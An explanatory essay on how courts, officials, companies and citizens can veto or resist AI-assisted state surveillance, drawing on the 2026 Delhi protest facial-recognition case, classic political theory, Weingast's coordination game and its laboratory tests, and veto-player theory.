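# Rule-of-law checks and citizens' vetoes against AI surveillance and totalitarian control

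## The question and the terms it needs

Rule-of-law checks and citizens' vetoes are ways for courts, officials, companies and ordinary people to stop a state from doing something to them or through them. Political theorists have argued since at least the seventeenth century over whether such checks protect a society from tyranny or merely weaken its government. Artificial intelligence has reopened the argument because software can now do part of the watching, sorting and matching that once took many clerks and police officers. If a state needs fewer people for this work, there may be fewer who can refuse to do it.

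### A list of everyone at a protest

Mass surveillance is the collection or analysis of data on a whole population without prior suspicion of each person. An example is a government ordering a list of everyone who attended a protest, compiled from street cameras, phone records and private messages. Officials across the US immigration agency ICE already have access to tools that could help compile such a list, namely smartphone location data and facial recognition apps, according to a document leaked to the news site 404 Media and described by Cushing in *surveillance tech* (2026).

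In the summer of 2026, police in Delhi assembled much of the camera equipment needed to make such a list, though they deny making one. Tens of thousands of students had gathered at Jantar Mantar, the capital's customary protest ground, after the authorities voided the national medical entrance exam because of a leaked paper. The Cockroach Janta Party (CJP), which began as a satirical meme, led the protests. *In Modi's India, somebody is always watching* (Inzamam and Kar, 2026) describes AI-enabled street cameras, a permanent surveillance tower, several drones, and a van whose eight cameras matched faces against police databases in real time. In August the police told India's Supreme Court that the system had picked out 2,873 people with criminal records between 20 and 26 July. They added that it did not build profiles of everyone present, according to *Facial recognition tech used at CJP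 protests* (Roy, 2026).

The denial matters, but it describes how the police say they set up the system, and they could set it up differently. A camera used to find 2,873 faces has to examine every face that passes. Whether the system searches for known suspects or lists everyone who attends depends on the database it uses and how long the police keep data on faces that don't match. A person can have a "record" here without a conviction, since the police say the database covers people accused of serious offences.

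Several people and groups could stop an order for the full list or limit its effect. The people it would name could try to stay out of the data by leaving their phones at home or covering their faces, or they could go to court afterwards. William Tharien, a 19-year-old student, told Inzamam and Kar that police at a metro station were recognising students from footage by their bags or the style of their masks. If he is right, wearing a mask may offer less protection than people expect. A judge could refuse to authorise the search, where the law requires a judge's approval, or declare it unlawful later if somebody sues. The analyst who runs the matching could refuse, or do the work slowly and badly, and so could the police officer who has to turn a name into an arrest. The company that supplies the AI could decline the contract or switch off a feature. The crowd could also return the next day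 at twice the size, making the list of little use if the government has no room to jail so many people.

An analyst who refuses to do surveillance work stops nothing if a colleague will do it, and neither does a company whose competitors are willing. A judge is harder to bypass when the law requires their signature. A person on a surveillance list may have no chance to object, because they may never learn that the list exists.

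### Checks, vetoes and resistance

Under the rule of law, public, general rules bind officials, including rulers, and other people can enforce those rules against them. Some definitions are broader, such as the World Bank's from 2003, which adds equal treatment, human dignity and access to justice. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, by Hadfield and Weingast, quotes that definition but traces the narrower idea back to Aristotle. It also cites John Locke, who described arbitrary power as "governing without settled standing laws", and Friedrich Hayek, who held that a government must fix and announce its rules beforehand so that people can foresee how it will use force. Delhi's cameras pose a problem even under the narrower definition because, as Kava and Karunakaran point out in *Explained* (2026), India has no dedicated law on facial recognition. A citizen who wants to hold the police to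 a rule has to argue from the general right to privacy.

A veto point is a stage at which someone can stop an act of the state, such as a court hearing, a legislative vote or an official's signature. At a hearing where a judge may quash one search, for example, the government can lose without its policy changing. A veto player is a person or body who must agree before policy can change, such as an upper house that has to pass every surveillance bill.

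An individual veto is one person's effective power to stop a state act that targets them or needs their help. Collective resistance is refusal or protest by enough people at once to make a state act fail or weaken the ruler. The main difference is the number of people involved. The state can take one taxpayer to court for withholding payment, but if a million do it, the treasury runs short and the courts can't handle all the cases.

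Individual vetoes come in four kinds. The most familiar is the legal challenge, in which a person asks a court to stop or undo the act, but it is slow. The Delhi High Court heard a petition against the surveillance on 24 July, midway through the week covered by the police's later count. *Delhi HC Hears Arguments on Protest Surveillance, Right to Privacy* (ANI, 2026) reports that the petitioner's lawyer argued that people keep their right to privacy in a public place even during a protest, and that the central government answered that filming protests is a routine public-order measure. Four days later, the court suggested that the petitioner study the police's operating procedures and the data protection act and then file a new petition, according to *Jantar Mantar Protests* (Prasad, 2026).

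The Supreme Court agreed to hear a separate challenge on 13 August. The Pioneer's *SC to hear plea against Delhi Police's facial recognition use at protest* (2026) identifies the petitioner as A. A. Rahim, a member of the upper house, who alleges that the police acted in a "complete legal vacuum" and without assessing the effect on privacy. Rahim wants the court to restrain indiscriminate biometric surveillance of peaceful assemblies until Parliament passes a law on it. Hindustan Times' *SC to test legality of Delhi Police use of facial recognition* (2026) adds that the petition asks for private vendors to permanently delete the data they collected. The court can still grant these requests, but the scanning in July has already happened.

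Refusing to carry out an order is quicker, since it can stop the act before it happens. This option is open to insiders such as analysts, police officers, soldiers and engineers. Rwanda's 2003 constitution, written after the genocide, gives every citizen the right to defy a superior's order that seriously and manifestly violates human rights. Ginsburg, Lansberg-Rodriguez and Versteeg (2013) cite it in their survey of such clauses, *When to Overthrow your Government*. Someone who refuses still risks being punished, and a replacement may be ready to carry out the order.

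People can also withhold their labour or taxes. This seldom blocks a particular order, but it makes governing harder in general. It takes time and many people, and a state can suspend this power by law when it matters most. The German constitution, or Basic Law, protects unions and forbids most forced labour, yet Article 12a allows a law to restrict citizens' right to leave their jobs once the country is in a state of defence.

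Concealment denies the state the information it would act on. Its appeal is that people can use it without a court or allies. The drawbacks are that people who hide cannot easily tell whether they have succeeded, and that a kidnapper can use the same methods as a dissident.

Legal challenge and concealment are mostly useful to the people a state targets, while refusal and the withdrawal of labour are useful to the people whose help it needs. Automation affects the two groups differently. Software that replaces an analyst removes the analyst's chance to refuse but doesn't change the target's ability to sue.

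### Rights on paper

A constitution can grant a right without giving anyone the power to use it. To block the list of protesters, a person has to know about it, get to a court or a lawyer in time, and come through the attempt unharmed, and then officials have to obey the ruling. Any of these can fail without a change to the constitution's text.

Germany's Basic Law shows how a constitution can open such a gap on purpose. In the Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection's English text, Article 19(4) lets anyone whose rights a public authority violates go to court. Article 10(2) makes an exception for the interception of letters and calls. Where the security of the state or the democratic order is at stake, a law may allow officials not to tell the person affected, and may replace the courts with a review body appointed by the legislature. There may be good reasons for this, since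 a spy told of a wiretap will stop talking. But the person affected loses the veto, and any remaining protection depends on the reviewers.

Besides courts, some constitutions provide a right to resist the government. Ginsburg and colleagues coded every national constitution from 1781 to 2011 and found that for over a century only about 5 percent had such a clause. The share reached about 10 percent in the 1980s and about 20 percent by the time they wrote. Under Article 20(4) of Germany's Basic Law, all Germans may resist anyone who seeks to abolish the constitutional order, "if no other remedy is available". Article 66 of Benin's constitution, reprinted in I-CONnect's *When to overthrow your government*, applies to coups and other seizures of power by force. It calls disobedience in those circumstances "the most sacred of rights and the most imperative of duties".

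Ginsburg and colleagues describe the right to resist as a second-order right, because its purpose is to secure the other rights. Unlike civil disobedience, which is nonviolent and aims at particular policies, it is a last resort against a regime and can involve force. A student who objects to the protest list could therefore hardly invoke Article 20(4) while the courts remain open.

The people who write a constitution may include a right to resist, which others could use to overthrow them, for at least two reasons. The clause can serve as a focal point, a publicly known rule or event that lets people expect the same response from one another and so act together. Leaders who took power by force may also want to justify what they did. Jerry Rawlings put a right to resist into Ghana's constitution in 1979, just after his own coup. The statistics are consistent with both motives. A recent democratic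 transition was associated with a 1.54 percentage point increase in the chance that a country would adopt the right, and a coup with a 0.86 point increase in each of the next five years, though the association with coups came from Latin America alone. The study presents these results only as correlations.

A right's presence in a constitution is weak evidence that anybody can use it. António de Oliveira Salazar's dictatorship wrote into Portugal's 1933 constitution a right to resist any order that infringed individual guarantees, and then ignored the guarantees.

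### Tyranny and stability

Authoritarian rule covers the many kinds of government that are unaccountable but have less than complete control. A government exercises totalitarian control when it seeks to direct all of social life and leave no organisation independent of the state. The political scientist Juan Linz drew this contrast in the 1960s from Franco's Spain, where the regime tolerated a limited pluralism among groups that did not threaten it.

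An authoritarian government might want the list of protesters in order to arrest the organisers before the next march. This is preventive repression, which means watching, censoring or detaining people to stop opposition before it organises. A totalitarian government would also want to reach the protesters' employers, schools and families, and would not allow an independent bar association to represent them. But the more people fear a ruler, the less he can learn about what his subjects and officials really think. Political scientists call this the dictator's dilemma.

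The word "stable" causes more confusion than either of these, because people in the debate use it for three different things. A policy is stable if it rarely changes. A constitution is stable if it survives, even if governments and policies under it change every few years. A tyranny is stable if it lasts, as Salazar's regime did, outliving him until army officers overthrew it in 1974. People who say vetoes make a society stable usually mean that its constitution survives, while critics who complain of paralysis mean that its policies rarely change. People who fear AI in this debate are worried about a lasting tyranny. A veto that makes new surveillance laws hard to pass will generally make old ones hard to repeal too.

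### Hobbes, Locke and Madison

In *Leviathan*, published in 1651 at the end of the English civil wars, Thomas Hobbes argued that dividing sovereign power dissolves it. His reason was that if some subjects claim the sovereign has broken the covenant and others deny it, there is "no Judge to decide the controversie", and the dispute returns to force. This is a strong objection to individual vetoes, because if each person decides when refusal is justified, no refusal settles anything. But he also thought that no one can give up the right to defend their own body, so a condemned man may fight his guards, although the sovereign has no duty to let him win.

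Locke, writing some four decades later, gave the people a remedy. They enter society to protect their property and other rights, so legislators who set out to destroy those rights put themselves in a state of war with the people, who no longer owe them obedience. Critics said this would invite constant revolt. Locke replied that people put up with a great deal, and that one or a few oppressed men cannot disturb a government while the rest feel unconcerned. He thus concedes that an isolated victim has a right but no way to enforce it, which should worry anyone who relies on individual vetoes.

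James Madison wanted checks on government that would operate long before a revolution. In *Federalist* No. 51, one of the essays of 1787–88 urging Americans to ratify their constitution, he called dependence on the people the primary control on government and then asked for "auxiliary precautions". The main one was to divide power among departments and give the members of each the constitutional means and personal motives to resist the others. He expected officeholders to guard their own positions, not to be virtuous. He shared some of Hobbes's worry, writing that a government must first be able to control the governed and only then be made to control itself. Courts later took over part of the role that Locke had given to rebellion. Ginsburg and colleagues note the argument that judicial review, the power of judges to strike down unlawful acts of government, domesticated the right to resist.

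### The two positions

The case for vetoes starts from the observation that total control requires many small acts. Someone has to match the face, sign the warrant, make the arrest, run the prison and keep the power on. If each person can block the act that affects them, a would-be tyrant has to overcome thousands of separate vetoes, even after seizing the presidency. This protection does not depend on the ruler's character, so it also works under a bad ruler, when people need it.

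The realpolitik argument is that a state keeps checks on itself only while they serve its power, and will drop them once it can do without consent. On this view, rulers tolerated courts and parliaments because they needed taxes, soldiers and skilled work from people who could withhold them. If machines did the work and the surveillance, the state would no longer need to tolerate these checks. There would be no human analysts to refuse surveillance work, and people could still sue, but the government would obey the judgment only if it chose to.

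Both sides can accept that vetoes have restrained governments in the past. They disagree about why, and so about whether a veto still has any force once the state no longer needs the person who holds it.

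## How citizens acting together hold a government to its rules

Locke's isolated victim has a right but cannot enforce it unless other people take his side. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast uses a game to model when they will do so, treating the protection of rights as a problem of coordination among citizens. In his model, officials respect limits on their power when it is in their interest, which it is when enough citizens would react together to a breach. He calls such limits self-enforcing because no higher authority enforces them.

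### A ruler and two groups

The game has three players, a ruler and two groups of citizens, A and B. The ruler moves first and can either respect the rights of both groups or take property from one or both of them. Each group then decides whether to challenge him or acquiesce, without knowing the other's choice. The ruler can withstand a challenge from one group but not from both.

*Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) assigns payoffs to a version of the game. If the ruler takes nothing, he gets 6 and each group gets 8. Each group he takes from loses 6, but he gains only 3 from it because half of what he seizes is wasted. If he takes from only one group, he gives 1 of the 3 to the other as a bribe. A group that challenges him loses 1, whether or not the challenge succeeds. The table lists payoffs in the order ruler, A, B.

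| Ruler's choice | Neither challenges | Only A challenges | Only B challenges | Both challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take from nobody | 6, 8, 8 | 6, 7, 8 | 6, 8, 7 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Take from both | 12, 2, 2 | 12, 1, 2 | 12, 2, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Take from A, pay B | 8, 2, 9 | 8, 1, 9 | 8, 2, 8 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Take from B, pay A | 8, 9, 2 | 8, 8, 2 | 8, 9, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |

Suppose the ruler robs both groups. Each group does better to challenge him if it expects the other to do the same, since it then gets 7 instead of 2. If it expects to be alone, it does better to keep quiet and get 2 instead of 1. Either outcome can last, depending on what the groups expect of each other.

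If the ruler robs only A, however, B gets 9 by keeping quiet, 8 by challenging alone and 7 by joining A in a successful challenge, so B keeps quiet whatever A does. A can work this out, so it keeps quiet too, and the ruler ends up with 8 instead of 6. This works even if B doesn't dislike A and understands what is happening. Cason and Mui mention that economists have described Mobutu, the former ruler of the Congo, as using such tactics to avoid any effective challenge.

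An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own choice. Played once, this game has three equilibria: the ruler robs both groups and nobody resists, he robs only A, or he robs only B. He never leaves both groups alone in equilibrium, although that would give the highest total payoff, 22 compared with 19 when he robs one group and 16 when he robs both.

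### Repeated play and the use of a constitution

The groups can do better if they expect to face the same ruler again, because B may be the next victim. In Weingast's solution, each group challenges every violation, whoever the victim is, as long as the other group has always done so too. If either group fails to challenge a violation, cooperation ends and the ruler robs both from then on.

When the ruler robs A, B gets 9 today and 2 in every later round if it keeps quiet, or 7 today and 8 in every later round if it joins A. Joining means giving up 2 today to gain 6 in each later round. If B values a payoff in the next round at a fraction *d* of the same payoff today, the later gains are worth 6*d*/(1 − *d*). This exceeds 2 when *d* is greater than 1/4, so B does not have to be especially patient. The ruler expects to end up with 0 and therefore leaves both groups alone, so neither has to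 mount a challenge.

Repetition does not rule out the bad outcome. If everyone expects the ruler to rob A each year and nobody to resist, no one can gain by acting differently, so he goes on robbing A. The payoffs are the same in both cases, and only the expectations differ.

A constitution can help without changing any number in the table. It can serve as a focal point by giving both groups a public list of acts that call for a response. When the ruler commits one of those acts against A, B knows that A expects help, and the ruler knows this too. A pact between rival elites can serve the same purpose.

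Weingast applies the game to England's Glorious Revolution. In the early 1680s Charles II moved against the Whigs, who had tried to keep his Catholic brother from the throne, and the Tories went along with it. Once the brother became king as James II, he turned on the Tories too. Leaders of both parties then supported his removal in 1688, and the Declaration of Rights listed royal acts that neither party would tolerate again. Weingast (2005), in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty*, discusses this as one example of how constitutions often come out of crises. The game suggests that this is because only a ruler who violates the rights of both groups, as James did, leaves neither with a bribe to lose by resisting.

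A written constitution is far from enough to hold a government to its rules. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012) estimate that democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 have a half-life of sixteen years. Their explanation is that a constitution survives only if everyone with the power to overturn it, including a president who has just lost an election, has a reason not to.

### Law as a shared list of violations

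Citizens can enforce a rule together only if they agree on when someone has broken it. Hadfield and Weingast model this difficulty with two buyers and a seller, who could equally be two citizens and a sovereign. In each period the seller can do something that benefits him but harms a buyer. Each buyer has a private opinion about which of these acts are wrong. The buyers can punish the seller only by refusing to deal with him for one period, and only a boycott by both will deter him. They cannot talk to each other, so each has to guess whether the other also thinks an act is wrong.

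Hadfield and Weingast solve the problem by adding an institution that publicly classifies conduct as permitted or as a breach of the rules. This institution does not need to control any police. They point out that ancient Athens had a good deal of legal order without a specialised enforcement agency, and gold-rush California had some before it had a state government. They doubt that the rule of law is feasible where a state agency with a monopoly on force is its only enforcer, because the support of ordinary citizens is critical.

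Only some sets of rules would make a boycott work. Any rule about which side of the road to drive on will do as long as everybody follows it, but a boycott costs buyers money. A buyer will join a boycott over somebody else's injury only if the rules also cover enough of the wrongs that this buyer cares about. If the rules protect just one buyer, the other has no reason to take part, and the seller can do as he likes.

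The buyers also need to be able to predict how the institution will classify an act. Hadfield and Weingast derive most of the qualities that legal philosophers ask of law from this requirement. The rules must be public, clear, consistent and stable, and they must apply to future conduct. Some person or body has to settle doubtful cases, as the Law Speaker did in medieval Iceland, and must do so by impersonal reasoning that others can follow. People also need a way to bring and argue new cases, since nobody can list every violation in advance. The rules can leave little room for ambiguity, because a buyer who is sure that an act is a breach will still hesitate if the other buyer might see it differently.

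India had no dedicated law on facial recognition, so it was very unclear whether the police cameras scanning faces in Delhi broke the rules. People who had never been to Jantar Mantar, a protest site in the city, had little reason to think that other Indians would treat the scanning as a violation. A Supreme Court ruling against it could change that expectation even if the police were slow to obey.

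A rule can also be clear but too narrow. *Missing Discussions* (2024), a paper on the absence of institutional limits on rulers in Islamic political thought, gives the example of a divine law that fixes a 10 percent tax on certain goods without fully specifying how the ruler may spend the money. The ruler's subjects could all recognise an illegal tax, but they would find it harder to agree on whether an expense was illegal.

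### When one person will join

In Weingast's model, each group acts as one person, but real groups consist of people who decide separately and run separate risks. Suppose a citizen gains 10 from resisting if the resistance succeeds, loses 6 if it fails, and gets 0 by staying at home. Resisting is then worth 10*p* − 6(1 − *p*) on average, where *p* is the chance of success. This is positive only when *p* exceeds 6/16, or 37.5 percent. If the loss from failure rises to 30 because the police are sure to identify everyone who took part, *p* must exceed 30/40, or 75 percent.

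Better cameras can keep people at home without a harsher punishment or any other change in the law. Suppose an identified resister faces a penalty of 30. If the police can identify one resister in five, the expected loss from failure is 6. If they can identify half, the expected loss rises to 15, and a citizen needs a 60 percent chance of success for resisting to be worthwhile.

This arithmetic works only if the 10 goes solely to people who resist. If a march forces the government to end censorship, people who stayed at home can read the newspapers too. In a crowd of a million, one person's presence hardly affects *p*, so a citizen who cares only about the result would let others take the risk. The 10 must therefore be something only participants receive, such as self-respect, standing among friends or a post in the new government. The two-group game avoids this difficulty because neither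 group can win without the other.

### Hidden discontent and cascades

The chance of success depends on how many people join, and people differ in how many others they need to see join first. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) that changing one person's threshold can change what a whole crowd does. In his example, one of 100 people in a square will riot alone, another will join once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on up to the most cautious, who waits for 99. Each rioter sets off the next until all 100 are rioting. If the person who was waiting for one rioter is replaced by someone waiting for two, one person riots and no one follows, though a pollster could hardly have told the two crowds apart beforehand.

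The economist Timur Kuran applied this reasoning to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe in *Now Out of Never* (1991). People who disliked the regime had supported it in public because open dissent was dangerous, a habit he calls preference falsification. As a result, each underestimated how many others felt the same way. When the first large demonstrations in East Germany went ahead in the autumn of 1989 without a massacre, more people felt safe enough to join, which encouraged others who had been more afraid. Kuran cites a survey from a few months later in which about three-quarters of East Germans said the revolution had completely surprised them.

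*Missing Discussions* contains a mathematical model with a similar jump. In its limiting case, almost all citizens in the majority revolt when the average cost of revolting is below a certain threshold, and almost none revolt when it is above. For a government close to the threshold, a small change in the danger of protesting could determine whether a mass protest happens.

These theories are better at explaining why revolutions come as a surprise than at predicting them, because nobody can observe the thresholds in advance. They are also hard to refute, since if a country stays quiet, one can always say that its people needed to see a larger crowd before protesting.

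They do suggest how an individual veto could matter even when it fails. One person's refusal rarely stops a state, but if it is public, other people learn that somebody shares their view and see how the government responds. A lawsuit can have this effect even if the judge dismisses it, while successful concealment cannot, because no one hears of it. Who refuses should also matter. People already assume that protesters object to surveillance, so they learn little when one complains. They would learn more if an analyst gave up a well-paid job to avoid compiling the list.

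### The game in the laboratory

Cason and Mui (2006), in *Communication and Coordination in the Laboratory Collective Resistance Game*, had people play a version of Weingast's game for money. Without communication, the participants playing the ruler left both citizens alone only 7 percent of the time. When the two citizens could tell each other whether they intended to resist, the figure rose to between 25 and 37 percent, depending on whether they did so before or after the ruler moved. The messages were not binding, so purely selfish players should have ignored them. The citizen who receives the bribe always earns more by not resisting, so some participants were evidently willing to lose money to defeat a ruler who was robbing somebody else. Rigdon and Smith replicated the effect of communication in 2010 and also found signs that players were not purely selfish.

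The 2012 study added 378 participants in 42 sessions at Purdue University in the United States and Monash University in Australia, and compared them with 144 from the earlier work. The instructions avoided political language, including any mention of rulers or resistance. "Person 1" picked an "earnings square", and the other two then chose X or Y. Some participants met new partners every round, as in the earlier work. Others stayed in the same group of three for eight rounds, for fifty, or until an eight-sided die came up 8. In half of the main treatments, the two citizens could send each other a private message, again X or Y, before they chose.

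The table shows average rates after round 20, by which time participants had learned the game. Joint resistance means that both citizens challenged a ruler who had robbed one of them.

| Time a group stayed together | Violations, no messages | Violations, with messages | Joint resistance, no messages | Joint resistance, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 92.5% | 75.3% | 7.1% | 14.8% |
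| Eight rounds | 79.8% | 60.1% | 8.4% | 16.0% |
| Until the die showed 8 | 87.9% | 53.2% | 9.5% | 26.9% |
| Fifty rounds | 67.4% | 44.3% | 14.0% | 22.4% |

Violations fell in every case when citizens could communicate, though the evidence is weaker for the eight-round groups. Repetition had less effect than communication. Without messages, staying together for fifty rounds clearly reduced violations, eight rounds had a marginal effect, and the die had no significant effect. In the published version, Cason and Mui (2014) conclude that repetition alone is far from sufficient. Results also varied widely between sessions. Joint resistance ranged from 0 to 88.9 percent across the six fifty-round sessions with messages, as one might expect in a game where either resistance or resignation can become the norm.

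Repeating the game helps citizens less than hoped because the ruler can use repetition too. Weingast considered how the two groups could punish each other for keeping quiet, but Cason and Mui point out that a ruler can also punish a beneficiary for speaking up, by making that person the next victim. They looked at the eight-round games in which violations persisted. In nine of these, the ruler began by robbing one citizen and only the beneficiary resisted. In eight of those nine, he then switched to robbing the beneficiary. Where both citizens had resisted, he switched victims in 10 of 13 games.

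Another set of eight-round games tested whether the threat of retaliation kept beneficiaries quiet. The citizens' labels were shuffled every round, so the ruler could see that someone had resisted but not who. Beneficiaries resisted 30.2 percent of the time instead of 12.8 percent, and joint resistance rose from 8.4 to 24.8 percent. Private messages had raised joint resistance to only 16.0 percent in games of the same length.

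The messages support the idea that it matters who refuses. When only the victim announced an intention to resist, both citizens then resisted in at most 4 percent of cases. The rate was 12 to 33 percent when only the beneficiary announced it, and 48 to 70 percent when both announced it. Privacy also matters, because in the 2006 study citizens sent different messages when the ruler could read them, and rulers used what they read to choose their victims.

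Rulers also learned to divide the citizens by targeting one at a time. In the first ten rounds, when a ruler tried to rob both citizens at once, they successfully resisted together 69 percent of the time. After that, 95.5 percent of violations targeted only one citizen.

The percentages are not estimates for a real dictatorship. A student who resisted and failed lost a little money, while a dissident may lose a job or go to prison. There were also only two citizens to coordinate, and neither could leave resisting to a crowd. The comparisons between treatments are more useful, especially the one with shuffled labels, where the payoffs stayed the same and only the ruler's knowledge changed.

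### Disagreement, partisanship and profit

Everyone in the laboratory could see when the ruler had taken something, but citizens outside it often disagree about whether that has happened, and some who agree that it has may not mind. For *Democracy in America?* (2020), the political scientists Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik asked Americans to choose between invented candidates, some of whom supported undemocratic measures such as ignoring court rulings by judges from the other party or prosecuting journalists. Only a small fraction of respondents put democratic principles ahead of their other preferences. Strong partisans and people with more extreme policy views were less likely to do so.

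Partisanship lets a ruler divide citizens without bribing them. In the game, he pays the beneficiary out of what he takes from the victim, so he loses if he offers more than 3. He pays nothing extra when the beneficiary's reward is a victory over a hated opponent. Suppose B receives no bribe of 1 but values such a victory at 5. By defending A's rights, B would give up 6 today to gain 6 in each later round. That is worthwhile only if B values the next round more than half as much as the present one, whereas a quarter was enough with the bribe.

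Choices between invented candidates may not match what people do in a real election. They also don't show why a voter accepts the violation. One voter may think prosecuting the journalist is legitimate, while another knows it is an abuse but wants lower taxes more. A clear law or a respected court might change the first voter's mind, but it would have little effect on the second, who already knows the candidate is breaking the rules.

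The United States before the Civil War shows that citizens can protect their own rights while leaving an abuse in place. Mittal and Weingast (2013) argue in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions* that American constitutional democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800, except on slavery. An agreement to balance the number of free and slave states gave the South a veto in the Senate. Weingast argues in *American Civil War Project* that this made the national government's promise not to harm slavery credible. Northerners could not succeed in attacking slavery and stood to lose by trying, so most left it alone.

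Each time the country expanded, the two sides had to agree on how to extend the balance. They did so in the compromises of 1820 and 1850 but failed in 1861. No constitution can enforce itself if one side expects to win a civil conflict easily, or if the stakes are so large that the losses from fighting seem small by comparison. The economist Grossman applies this reasoning to the secession of the eleven Southern states and to the National Socialist revolution in Germany in 1933.

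The balance between North and South protected slaveholders for as long as it held. Enslaved people, who numbered almost four million by 1860, had no say in it. Hadfield and Weingast allow for this in their model, where the rules have to satisfy only the people whose participation is essential to enforcement. North and South each had to consider the other's interests to keep the peace, but neither needed the consent of enslaved people.

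## Whether many vetoes make a society stable

The slave states' veto in the Senate helped the American constitution survive for seventy years and made slavery harder to end. A veto that could block the list of protesters could just as easily block a law ordering the police to destroy it. People who argue for vetoes usually have the first kind of case in mind. Whether more vetoes make people safer therefore depends on who holds them and what the state is already doing.

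### How veto players freeze policy

The political scientist George Tsebelis wanted to compare countries that his colleagues had put in separate categories, such as presidential and parliamentary. Tsebelis (1995) does this by counting their veto players, which can be institutions, such as a president or a legislative chamber, or parties in a governing coalition. A British-style government with a single-party majority has only one veto player, while a coalition has several. In *Veto Players* (2002), he uses the count to compare the United States, which has a president and two chambers, with Denmark, which has one chamber and many parties.

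In this theory, policy changes less when there are more veto players and when their preferences are further apart. It also changes less when the members of each veto player agree, because opponents can form a different majority in a divided chamber.

Suppose the police keep images of people who match no suspect for 90 days, and two parties must agree on any new limit. One prefers 0 days and the other 30, and each accepts any limit closer to its preference than the present one. They can settle somewhere between 0 and 30 days. If an interior ministry that prefers 120 days also has a veto, the limit stays at 90, because the ministry rejects any cut and the parties reject any increase. If the ministry preferred 15 days, its veto would make no difference, because it would accept any deal the parties were likely to reach. The same is true of adding a hundred officials with vetoes who prefer limits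 between 0 and 30 days.

Tsebelis also argues that many veto players make judges more independent. A legislature that dislikes a court's interpretation of a law can pass a new law only if all the veto players agree. Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, notes that the theory also connects the potential for policy change to the stability of governments and whole regimes. A government unable to respond to a crisis could fall, and the constitution might fall too.

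*Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs*, a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, uses the theory of repeated games to argue that a country with many veto players need not be slow to adapt. Parties that expect to bargain with each other for years can trade a concession now for one later, so some countries can be both more predictable and more adaptable than others. This is plausible for parties in a lasting coalition, but less so for parties that each hope to destroy the other at the next election.

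### The cost of agreement

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked how many people's consent a rational person would require before a group could act. They distinguished two kinds of cost. External costs are the harms a person expects from other people's decisions, and decision-making costs are the time and effort a person expects to put into reaching agreement.

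External costs fall as the number of people who must agree rises. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock put them at zero under unanimity, since nobody will accept a harm they can block. Decision-making costs rise with the number who must agree, and they rise fastest near unanimity, when the last few people can demand more in return for agreeing. *The Costs of Decision-Making* concedes that dictatorship is the most efficient rule if only decision-making costs count. The best rule is the one with the lowest sum of external and decision-making costs.

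Suppose *q* is the share of people who must agree, the external cost to each person is 100(1 − *q*)², and the decision-making cost is 50*q*². Under a dictatorship, where *q* is close to 0, the two costs add up to about 100. The total is 50 under unanimity and 37.5 under a simple majority. It is lowest, at 33.3, when two-thirds must agree. If the decision could do four times as much harm, the external cost would be 400(1 − *q*)² and the share with the lowest total would rise to eight-ninths. Buchanan and Tullock likewise expected people to demand broader agreement for decisions that threaten basic rights than for routine ones. So someone could want a veto over their own imprisonment but not over the road budget.

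Unanimity looks safe in this model partly because the external-cost curve counts the harm a group does by deciding but leaves out the harm it fails to stop. Buchanan and Tullock recognise this second harm in *The Rule of Unanimity*, where they treat a failure to act together as leaving an external cost in place. If bargaining cost nothing, the people harmed could pay whoever was blocking the remedy. In practice, protesters would have to raise enough money to pay the interior ministry to agree to shorten the 90 days.

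### Five vetoes and fifty

Suppose *n* officials must all approve an act before the state can carry it out. Each independently approves an abusive act with probability 0.5 and a useful one with probability 0.9. The chance that all of them approve is then 0.5ⁿ for an abusive act and 0.9ⁿ for a useful one.

| Officials who must approve | Abusive acts that pass | Useful acts that pass |
|---|---|---|
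| 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 72.9% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 59.0% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 34.9% |
| 50 | almost none | 0.5% |

Five officials block nearly all the abuses, but also 41 percent of the useful acts. Five more would block most of the remaining abuses, which are 3 percent of the original number, and another 24 percent of all useful acts. If abusive and useful proposals are equally common, and an abuse does as much harm as a useful act does good, the best number of officials is three. If an abuse is ten times as bad, the best number is seven, and if it is a hundred times as bad, the best number is eleven, still far fewer than fifty.

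All this depends on the officials deciding independently. Suppose instead that one faction appointed all of them, and that in 80 percent of cases they follow its leader, who approves acts with the same probabilities as each official. Five such officials let through 41 percent of abuses, and fifty let through 40 percent. The extra 45 also reduce the share of useful acts that pass from 84 to 72 percent. Adding one independent judge would help far more. If five officials always followed the leader, the judge would halve the share of abuses that pass, from 50 to 25 percent.

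The officials in this example can each stop the whole act, but most individual vetoes cover only one person's case. If each of 1,000 protesters has an even chance of keeping their own name off the police list, the vetoes fail to protect about 500 of them, and the rest of the government carries on as usual. Narrow vetoes like these don't cause paralysis unless an act needs nearly everyone's cooperation, as taxation does.

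### The liberum veto in Poland

From the mid-seventeenth century, any deputy in the Sejm, the parliament of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, could end the session and cancel all the laws it had passed by shouting "Nie pozwalam!" ("I do not allow!"). This *liberum veto*, or free veto, was based on the idea that all nobles were equal. Each deputy spoke for the nobles of his region, so outvoting him would violate their equality.

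The rule grew out of an older custom of unanimous consent that had worked fairly well. Other deputies would persuade or frighten an objector into backing down, and if the objector held out, only the law in question failed. Later, deputies came to treat a session's laws as a single whole, so an objection to one defeated them all.

The first use of the liberum veto is traditionally dated to 1652, when Władysław Siciński refused to let a session run past its legal time limit. His refusal set a precedent, although he was not vetoing a law. In 1669 Adam Olizar, a deputy from Kyiv, broke up a Sejm before it had finished its business. The Sejm of 1688 collapsed before it had chosen its presiding officer.

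Vetoes wrecked half the sessions of the Polish Sejm under John III Sobieski, who reigned from 1674 to 1696. Only 8 of the 18 sessions under his successor, Augustus II, passed any laws, and only one did in the thirty years after his reign. About 150 Sejms met between 1573 and 1763, and 53 passed nothing. The historian Jacek Jędruch attributes 32 of those failures to the veto.

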